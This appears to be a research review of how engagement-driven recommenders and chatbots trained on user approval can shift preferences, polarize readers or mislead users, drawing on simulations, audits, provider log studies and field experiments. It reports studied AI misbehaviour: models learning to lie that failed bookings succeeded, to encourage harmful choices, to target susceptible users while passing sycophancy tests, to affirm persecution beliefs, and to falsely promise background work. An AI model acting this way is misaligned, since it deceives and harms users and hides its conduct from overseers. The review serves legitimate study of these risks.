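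The main reward came from trained annotators, because data on users' behaviour was noisy. But Nie and colleagues also chose training examples using predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The outer loop therefore exists, and its stated target is engagement. The rise in engagement would look the same whether the characters had become better company or their users had become more attached to them.

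### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

If a company cannot be sure that an incentive will stay hidden, it could try to measure the shift in users' preferences and penalize the system for causing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) sets out a way to do this before launch.

The company first trains a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates the preferences that best explain each next choice. The company then runs the model with the new recommender, simulating a choice, adding it to the user's history, updating the estimated preferences and repeating. This forecasts how tastes would develop under a recommender that no real user has tried.

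The forecast then needs a standard of comparison. Carroll and colleagues propose a set of "safe shifts", changes in preference that the designers trust not to be especially harmful. They measure how far a recommender departs from them by asking how much less a user with the safe preferences would value the items chosen:

Distance = Σ (value of the chosen item under the new preferences − its value under the safe preferences)

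The user's original preferences are one candidate for the safe preferences. In the two-period example, the second provocative item is worth 0.8 to the changed user but 0.4 to the original one, so the distance is 0.4. The company can add the original user's valuation to the system's objective. With equal weights, provocative content then scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, and calm content scores 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. Giving the original preferences any more weight makes calm content score higher.

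The other candidate is natural preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues' term for the tastes a user would develop if a recommender picked items at random. They tested both candidates on simulated users over ten steps. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, another used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement, and a third did the same but with comparisons to both candidates added to its objective.

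| Recommender | Engagement | Value judged by starting preferences | Value judged by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. Judged by their original preferences, what they ended up consuming had slightly negative value. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The short-sighted recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less.

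Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the recommender would gain from manipulation, so these figures don't measure how common manipulation is. The more useful result is that their method still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one when they replaced the true user dynamics with the model learned from past choices. But it gave the unpenalised one a total score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company that relied on such a model might correctly identify the worse of two feeds and still greatly underestimate how bad it was.

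A deeper objection is that no baseline for legitimate influence is neutral. Last year's feed may have shaped users' starting preferences, and penalising every departure from them would also penalise changes such as learning to love jazz. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed. A random feed isn't neutral either, because it reflects whatever publishers produce most of. If half of all videos are gambling promotions, about half of a random feed will be too.

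Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is a user who could consider all available content and choose freely how to develop, and they offer the random feed only as a practical approximation. They accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so their method will treat some harmless influence as suspect. That is tolerable when the method flags cases for people to examine, but harder to defend in an automatic penalty, because the engineers who choose the baseline then decide which changes in other people are acceptable. Leaving out the penalty is also a choice, because no preference shift then counts against the system.

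### A feedback loop that leaves tastes alone

A ranking system can also gain from a harmful loop without changing what anyone wants. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models readers who look for information about an uncertain fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each reader starts with a hunch and can see which side an article is on before clicking, but not how extreme it is. Most readers prefer articles on their own side, and all are more likely to click on items near the top. After reading, some like or share the article, but only if it is close to their own view, and readers with extreme views do so more often.

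The platform ranks articles by popularity. A click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a like or share adds a further amount, η (eta). When η is zero, likes and shares don't affect the ranking, and clicks cluster around the truth. When η is large, the articles that extreme readers like move up the page, where moderate readers on the same side click on them too. These clicks keep the articles near the top.

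Germano and colleagues compared a weight of η = 0 with η = 100. With the larger weight, engagement rose, the average distance between the articles people read and the truth rose from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what the two sides read rose from 1.8 to 2.8. These figures are in the model's own units and do not translate into a number of false stories. Personalising the ranking widened the gap further but had little effect on distance from the truth.

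The results depend on two assumptions. The first is that extreme readers like and share more, which surveys and platform data support for political news but not for sport or entertainment. The second is that the truth lies near the middle of the range of opinion, so promoting extreme articles necessarily increases misinformation. The result could be different on a question where one side is right, and Germano and colleagues acknowledge that large asymmetries may change it.

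They suggest taxing platforms for each like or share, which would reduce the profit from a high η. An ordinary A/B test would miss most of this loop because of interference between users. If a company raised η for 1% of its users but kept a shared popularity count, the other 99% would still largely determine which articles were popular.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, avoided this by giving each version its own ranking. They recruited 1,534 Americans, who chose from lists of ten articles about the same event and said whether they would like or share what they had read. Each person's choices changed the list that later participants saw. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same ranking. The other gave heavy weight to likes and shares and ranked articles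 separately for left, centre and right.

In the second version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less often on centrist articles. Clicking by participants in the centre did not change significantly. This is better evidence than a simulation alone, because real people supplied the clicks. An earlier stage with 432 participants also confirmed the behavioural assumptions. Participants with extreme views liked or shared about half of what they read, compared with 30–40% among the rest.

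The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for likes together, so it cannot separate their effects. In the accompanying simulations, personalisation had the larger effect. Each topic and version also had only three independent rankings, too few for a statistical test that treats each ranking as one observation. D'Ignazi and colleagues found significant differences by analysing single clicks or blocks of up to 50 clicks. They measured what people chose to read but did not test whether this changed their attitudes.

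### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Users' reactions are free and plentiful, which gives companies a reason to train chatbots on them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million examples to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with "love". The training combined this model's score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

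Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what can happen when approval is the main target. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, training made replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds in all four settings:

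- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for something destructive, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- When a flight booking failed, the model learned to claim that it had succeeded, since the user couldn't see the error.
- When users asked about politics, the model agreed with even their most extreme views.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model left out the drawbacks and so made them more likely to do it.

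Only the last setting has the same structure as the two-period example. The simulated user acts on the advice, has a good experience and rates later replies more highly, so the model gains by changing what the user does. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic. In the therapy chats, the model exploits a wish the user already has. Both are proxy failures of the kind Goodhart's law describes, but an investigator would look for changed behaviour by following users over time, and for exploitation by comparing how the model responds to different users on the same day.

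Even when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. A simplified calculation shows why 2% was enough. Suppose that the 2% approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of honest advice. A model that gives everyone honest advice earns approval from 98% of users, one that encourages everyone earns it from 2%, and one that tells the groups apart and responds accordingly earns it from 100%. Targeting the minority doesn't reduce approval from the majority, so even a large majority doesn't prevent it.

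Targeting requires some clue that distinguishes one user from another. The users' background descriptions provided such clues, for instance by implying that a person was gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot. Targeting also occurred when the descriptions did not say that the user was gullible.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixing standard safety examples into the training data, made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It improved the model's results on public safety tests, however, which could give a developer false confidence. The second used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of their trips, a subtler form of deception. After the original training,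 ordinary tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy) often showed no change, and they showed none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users instead of real ones, partly for ethical reasons. They argue that the result still holds if even a small minority of real people give feedback as the simulated users did. That is a fair reply to the objection that most people are not so easily pleased, but it does not show that a commercial model, trained on several signals at once, would learn the same behavior.

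A later experiment found that the outcome depends on what information the model has. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a model to be empathetic by rewarding it for the emotional reactions of simulated users. They varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from zero to 50%. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. The readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

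Before training, the model told 34% of at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training raised this rate by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers among the training users, and hardly changed it when there were none. The model could still distinguish at-fault posters from the others as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with either. Asking the model to say if they were wrong gave at-fault posters no measurable protection, as the rate rose by 11 points among those who asked and by 13 points among those who did not.

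When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model's behavior was much closer to that in the earlier experiment. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less than it had before training. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may be closer to this case, and one without that memory may be closer to the case in which goals were not stated. An audit for targeting would therefore need to vary the user's apparent history, while an audit for a general lowering of standards could use the same posts for everyone.

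Zhang and colleagues also tested empathetic models that other teams had released. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more than their base models did. Before testing, the researchers had predicted this increase for two of the models, but it was clear in only one. The released models differ from their base models in data, reward and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the user mix. As in Williams and colleagues' experiment, standard sycophancy tests barely detected the change. Both experiments measure what models do under a given reward, so they do not show whether the models have come to seek reward itself.

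### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied public persuasion rather than private conversations. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions. Twenty audience members, simulated by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write versions like the winner. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

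The best-known result is that a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. The engagement figure means that the simulated audience preferred the trained model's post to the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. It does not measure clicks or viewing time. The disinformation figure is a relative increase, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 to about 49 in a test set of 1,024. The table gives the corresponding figures for every model trained with text feedback.

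| Model and task | Win rate against untrained version | Type of falsehood | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
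| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |

Falsehood increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The headline result, more disinformation in Qwen's posts, was by far the largest increase, but Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches contained slightly more misrepresentation but became hardly any more persuasive, so there was little gain that the falsehoods could explain.

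Some summary figures also pair results from different training runs. The abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained without text feedback and the deception figure from Llama trained with it. The 22.3% rise in election disinformation is quoted beside a gain of 4.9 points, but it comes from a Qwen run that gained 2.4.

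El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of biographies. Populist language and misleading sales pitches increased again, by 19% and 18% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and social media disinformation rose by an average of 9%, down from 71% in the first experiment, and fell in three of the four trained models. The same language model played both audiences, using different descriptions, so a result that changes this much between them is weak evidence of how real readers would respond.

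Such low rates of falsehood are hard to measure reliably. GPT-4o classified the messages, and in a check of 20 social media posts, people agreed with it on 18. A sample of that size cannot rule out an error rate of several per cent, which would be as large as the rates in the table. Some of the falsehoods were also minor. One post about a bombing gave the number of dead as 80 when the article had said at least 78.

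### From a simulation to a deployed product

Simulations of this kind can establish that a mechanism is possible. They show that a system can manipulate users without being designed to, and that a susceptible minority can be enough to affect training. In the models of feeds, the researchers specify how users respond, and the harm follows from those rules, whereas in the chatbot experiments they specify only the users and the reward, and the model learns the strategy during training. Williams and colleagues' model, for example, learned to talk travellers out of their trips without being told to.

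A simulation cannot establish that the mechanism operates in a deployed product. That would require real users to reward the behaviour, the company to use that reward in training, and its other training signals and safeguards to fail to cancel the effect. There is early evidence on the first condition. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This suggests that persuasiveness can carry over from simulated buyers to real ones. The test did not establish whether the false claims caused this preference, and real buyers who receive the wrong product can complain or return it.

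A company could test whether its feed changes what people want by randomly giving one group the provocative feed and another the calm feed for a month, then showing both groups the same mixture. It would have to track everyone it had assigned, including people who stopped using the app. Otherwise, a feed that drove away users who prefer calm items would seem to have changed users' preferences. If the first group still clicked more on provocative items when both groups saw the same mixture, the feed would have changed their behaviour as well as their options. If the difference disappeared at once, the extra clicks during the month would have come from the items shown.

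## Audits: measuring what deployed systems show and say

An audit often does not need the company's help, whereas a test that assigns people to different feeds for a month usually does. An audit can also check whether behaviour that appeared in a simulation occurs in the deployed product. Most audits use one of four designs.

| Design | How it works | Steps of the causal chain it reaches |
|---|---|---|
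| Scripted accounts | Researchers program artificial users and record what the system recommends to them | Exposure, for the kind of user the accounts imitate; learned behaviour, if the accounts differ in only one respect |
| Donated data | Real users share their feeds, often through a browser extension | Exposure |
| Paired comparison | Researchers collect the actual feed and a baseline feed for the same person at the same time | Exposure due to the ranking; immediate effects on individuals, if the researchers also survey them |
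| Conversation logs | The provider classifies real chats, usually with another model | Learned behaviour and exposure; some signs of effects on individuals |

None of these designs measures the effect on society. They also have difficulty isolating the algorithm's role, because every recommendation has several causes. In *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022) write a recommendation as A(D, τ), where A is the algorithm, D is the data that trained it and τ (tau) is the system's information about this user. Someone who watches only dog videos will get a narrow feed from almost any algorithm, so a narrow feed is not in itself evidence of a fault in A. To learn about A, an auditor has to change an input and see how the output changes. Outsiders can change τ by creating accounts with different histories, but only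 the company can retrain the system on a different D.

### Scripted accounts and donated feeds

*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) used 360 bots, each with a new Google account and its own phone number. To avoid detection, the researchers gave the bots common American names. They registered every bot as a man between 30 and 40 and split the bots into six political groups of 60, from far left to far right. Because the accounts were otherwise alike, differences in their recommendations should reflect what they watched. But the bots followed a script, which real people don't, and the results may not hold for women or teenagers.

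A feed can also lean toward one party without any political bias in the algorithm if that party's videos attract more engagement. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), scripted accounts received a mix of videos that leaned Republican. To check whether engagement could explain this, the researchers modelled the mix TikTok would have recommended using only visible figures, such as views, likes, shares and follower counts, and compared it with the actual feeds. This benchmark is sensible but incomplete, because TikTok also predicts how long each person will watch, and outsiders cannot see those predictions.

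Audits that use feeds donated by real users don't need artificial accounts. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud et al., 2023) used such feeds to measure how much more or less often Twitter's algorithm showed a tweet than a neutral baseline would have. Tweets with no likes appeared 88% less often, while retweeted tweets appeared about 75% more often across most of the range of retweet counts. A system that predicts engagement would be expected to produce this pattern, but the algorithm's choices may also have affected engagement. The engagement counts were taken weeks after the tweets were posted, and a tweet that few people see is more likely to end up with no likes.

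### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) added a chronological baseline for each person. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. While an overlay hid the page, the extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Comparing the two feeds for the same person accounts for whom they follow, since people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets in any order.

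Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also placed it on a scale from far left to far right, said whether the author was hostile to the other side, and reported whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

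The table gives the main differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed usually vary.

| Outcome | Engagement feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Readers' view of their own political side | +0.08 |
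| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In the engagement feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Readers felt more of all four emotions, including happiness, with the engagement feed. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter keeps whichever ranking brings people back.

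The last two rows show that, at least for politics, engagement was a poor proxy for what users said they wanted. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. But users only slightly preferred the tweets it chose overall, and they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline.

One possible remedy is to rank by what users say they want. The researchers simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and picking the ten they rated highest. The new feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The engagement feed had shown people more of their opponents than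 the chronological one, at 16% of political tweets against 11%. A feed that gave users what they asked for would therefore be calmer partly because it agreed with them more. Its effect on how users felt about either side did not differ significantly from the engagement feed's.

It may be possible to reduce hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, attacks fell sharply and users did not see more of their own side. The researchers had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, far fewer than a platform has, and about half of those had been selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote.

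The study compares whole feeds, including tweets Twitter added from accounts people did not follow, so it does not isolate the effect of the weight the algorithm gives any one reaction. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because past recommendations helped determine whom people followed. People who post may also have learned to write what the algorithm ranks highly, in which case the comparison understates the long-run effect on content. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey, with 53% aged 18 to 34 compared with 33%. The study measured their immediate reactions to single tweets, and testing whether such reactions add up to a lasting change in attitude would take experiments that follow people over weeks.

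### How the method changed the answer on YouTube

In the late 2010s, many people came to believe that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down a "rabbit hole" from ordinary videos to extreme ones. Early auditors typically started from a chosen video and followed the recommendations, often at random. A 2022 overview of this work, *Systematic review*, found that most of the studies did not account for personalisation. Only two of the most recent studies used a browser plug-in to follow real users.

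Audits that use substitutes for real users can give a misleading picture. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* (2023) compared real users with two common substitutes, a browser with no history and YouTube's data interface for developers. Real users who searched for anti-vaccine content got more pro-vaccine videos and fewer irrelevant ones than either substitute returned. Following recommendations from a World Health Organization vaccine video led to very few anti-vaccine recommendations.

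Audits in which bots or people followed fixed viewing rules had found ideologically biased recommendations. Studies of real browsing records, however, had found that viewing of radical content did not, on average, rise over time or within a session, and that it closely matched what people consumed elsewhere online. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) argued in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that neither kind of study could establish the recommender's effect. The browsing records did not show what each user would have watched by simply accepting the recommendations, and the audits had no comparison with a user who ignored them.

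Their "counterfactual bots" supply both. The researchers took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American computer users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. Four bots with separate accounts first watched the same 60 videos as the real person, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. The other three followed YouTube instead: one always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the homepage. The difference estimates the user's own contribution:

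Preference = partisanship of the user's viewing − partisanship of the rule-following bot's viewing

Suppose a user's next 60 videos average 0.20 on a partisanship scale where zero is neutral, and the bot's average 0.12. An older audit would have recorded only the 0.12 and concluded that YouTube was steering the user towards partisan videos. Comparing the two averages leads to the opposite conclusion, because the user chose videos that were more partisan than those YouTube was offering.

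Bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the users whose viewing histories they had copied. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the history. A further experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. Homepage recommendations were more moderate than those in the sidebar. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also found that users who watch several far-right videos in a row tend to watch more partisan videos later. The bots' viewing indicated that this happened because the users' preferences had changed, not because the recommender had overreacted.

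A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone changes their habits. Bots with a far-right viewing history switched to watching what a centrist user watches. Far-right videos nearly disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

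This is much stronger evidence than the early audits about the recommender's influence on people with settled tastes, but weaker evidence about how they got those tastes. The histories come from people who were already using YouTube with recommendations on the screen. If the site had given someone a taste for extreme videos in 2018, the design would count that taste as the person's own preference in 2022. It therefore could not detect preference shifts of the kind that formal models describe.

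The findings don't refute the earlier warnings either. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and said the change cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that nobody outside YouTube can rebuild the older version to test it. Their bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and their panel data did not include viewing on phones.

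### Combining 151 audits

Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *8%–10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…*, pooled 151 audits from 33 studies of YouTube, search engines, Twitter, Facebook, TikTok and other services. They counted a recommendation as "bad" if it was potentially harmful, whether through misinformation, extremism, discrimination or risks to children and mental health. The mean rate was 10.1%, or 8.9% without three extreme cases, but half of the audits found less than 6%. In the smaller group of audits that also counted beneficial recommendations, such as accurate vaccine information, about 24% of recommendations were beneficial.

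To look for spirals, the researchers compared recommendations after harmful and beneficial starting points.

| Starting point | Harmful recommendations | Beneficial recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Beneficial content | 3.3% | 37.5% |

Harmful content was about three times as likely after a harmful start, but beneficial content led to more beneficial content more often than harmful content led to more harmful content. "Spiral" is a strong word for the harmful pattern. If each recommendation depended only on the one before, a person who began with harmful content and followed three recommendations at random would get three harmful ones about 0.1% of the time. The figure for beneficial content is about 5%.

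The harmful pattern also depends on which audits the analysis includes. The 3.3% figure excludes four audits from one study, which found that autoplay on popular children's channels often led to videos not made for children. With those audits included, the starting point made no significant difference to the rate of harmful recommendations. Hilbert and colleagues acknowledge that children may be at particular risk of moving from good content to bad.

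The 8–10% in the title of Hilbert and colleagues' paper is also not an estimate of what a typical user sees, because more than half of the audits concern YouTube and some auditors began by searching for conspiracy theories. Hilbert and colleagues found no significant difference between platforms and suggest regulating recommenders as a single class of product, with a risk rate similar to that of food defects. *Evaluating recommender systems*, a report by Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence (2023) for the British regulator Ofcom, argues instead that generalising about such varied systems is unhelpful and that the useful comparison is between design choices. The Ofcom report's position seems better supported. With only 13 audits each for TikTok and Facebook, a real difference could easily go undetected, and a defect rate does not measure how much harm each defect does.

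### What providers find in their conversation logs

Outsiders can send test prompts to a chatbot, but only the provider can see what it tells millions of real users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot service. It looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements with the model's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

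A small Claude model first removed irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and chats where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe. The researchers worked from summaries of similar conversations to protect privacy.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort users' beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for a problem of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those on health, and less than 1% of those on software development. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". This kind of agreement was the most common way beliefs became distorted, and outright invention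 was rare. The pattern is consistent with the sycophancy seen in training experiments with simulated users.

Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted on the chatbot's help and seemed to regret it, for instance after sending a message it had drafted. Sharma and colleagues regard these as minimum figures, since people rarely return to a chat to report the outcome.

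Among over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief, but those in which users had acted against their own values were rated well below average. Users evidently give low ratings when they notice a mistake, but have no reason to do so when they have come to believe something false.

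Real users therefore reward some of the same behaviour as the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments. To test whether training would pass this bias on to the model, Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a standard preference model, which scores replies during training, picked the highest-scoring ones. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so in this test the training signal neither passed on the users' bias nor corrected it.

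The ratings are for whole conversations, so a thumbs-up may have been for something else the chatbot did well. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply, a comparison made in experiments on sycophantic advice. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June, soon after Anthropic released its Claude 4 models. But the rise was gradual, and the people who leave ratings may have changed or become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

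Anthropic's researchers decided in advance what to look for, but OpenAI has tried a method that does not require this. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI judges search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood is getting worse, then work out whether the chatbot did something wrong. Other steps group the results into themes. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

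One problem was that ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and left someone waiting for hours. It answered a user's ambiguous question with a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows of data. In another conversation, it ended eight replies in a row by asking whether to continue, a harmless question that became irritating with repetition. As a check, the judges also picked up known differences between models, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o.

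However, a search that begins with unhappy users is likely to miss many cases of flattery and false belief. Flattery tends to please people, and the users in Anthropic's logs who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them and rated the conversations well.

### Classifier errors and control of the data

When a problem is rare, most of what even a very accurate classifier flags can be false alarms. Anthropic's figure of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the classifier wrongly gave the severe label to one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those 1,140 would be false alarms. The published margins of error reflect only the size of the sample, so they don't cover these errors.

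Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-point scale, since a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with either "mild" or "severe". The first filter also missed about 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe problems, and a classifier meant to find users who treated Claude as their master also flagged users who made Claude call *them* master. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their rates as precise, and the contrast between relationship advice and software is more reliable than any single percentage.

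OpenAI tested its judges on a set of conversations that contained more problems than ordinary traffic does. GPT-5 detected these problems better than the older models o3 and o1, and its severity scores were closer to those of human experts. But a judge can look much better on such a set than in use. Suppose a judge catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless chats. About 95% of its flags will be correct if half of the test chats contain a problem, but only about 15% will be correct if one real chat in a hundred does.

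A second, independent set of labels helps check the first. Milli and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the same questions about each tweet's content as their participants and got similar results. This is reassuring because the two have different weaknesses. For example, GPT-4 could not see images, while participants' politics may have biased their judgement. In the chatbot studies, each company used its own models to judge its own models, so the judge and the model being judged may share weaknesses.

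The provider also controls what data is available to study. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so its researchers had to use rated ones to study trends. OpenAI's judges read only chats from users whose settings permit it. Sheahan published examples of the problems but no figures for how common each one is. Milli and colleagues released their data and code, so anyone can rerun their analysis. Anthropic's researchers released their classification prompts, so another company could use them to measure its own chatbot in the same way, but outsiders cannot check the original count without the logs.

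## Field experiments on social media feeds

Audits don't show whether reading a feed for weeks changes people. To find out, researchers randomly assign volunteers to different feeds, let them use the platform as usual and survey them later. They most often measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, large changes to the feed had no measurable effect on affective polarization. Later experiments on other platforms did change political attitudes, though not always the same ones.

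### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with outside academics on experiments around the 2020 presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

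In the best-known experiment, a team led by political scientist Andrew Guess switched some users to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, while a control group kept the usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an account from Guess's university.

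On Facebook, the new feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut the share of uncivil posts by almost half. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and posts from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. People also spent much less time on both platforms. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, polarization on issues, political knowledge or turnout.

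The experiment changed several things at once. More dubious news and fewer insults could push attitudes in opposite directions, so the null result does not show that dubious news or insults are harmless.

Other experiments in the collaboration changed one thing at a time. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users and reduced the number of posts that half of them saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups. Of the roughly 260 posts a typical participant saw each day, the number from like-minded sources fell from 143 to 92. Most of the replacements came from sources with no clear leaning, so exposure to opposing views rose only slightly. Eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, showed no measurable change.

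Guess's team also removed all reshared posts from some Facebook feeds for three months. These users saw less political news and knew less about current events, but were no less polarized. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports a similar null result from removing political advertisements for six weeks before the election.

These experiments can rule out only effects large enough for them to detect. For affective polarization, the smallest detectable effect was about 0.03 standard deviations in the chronological-feed experiment and 0.019 in the like-minded experiment. Affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over four decades, or nearly 0.03 a year. The chronological-feed experiment could therefore have missed an effect as large as a typical year's growth. It provides no evidence of such an effect, but it does not show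 that Facebook's ranking has no effect.

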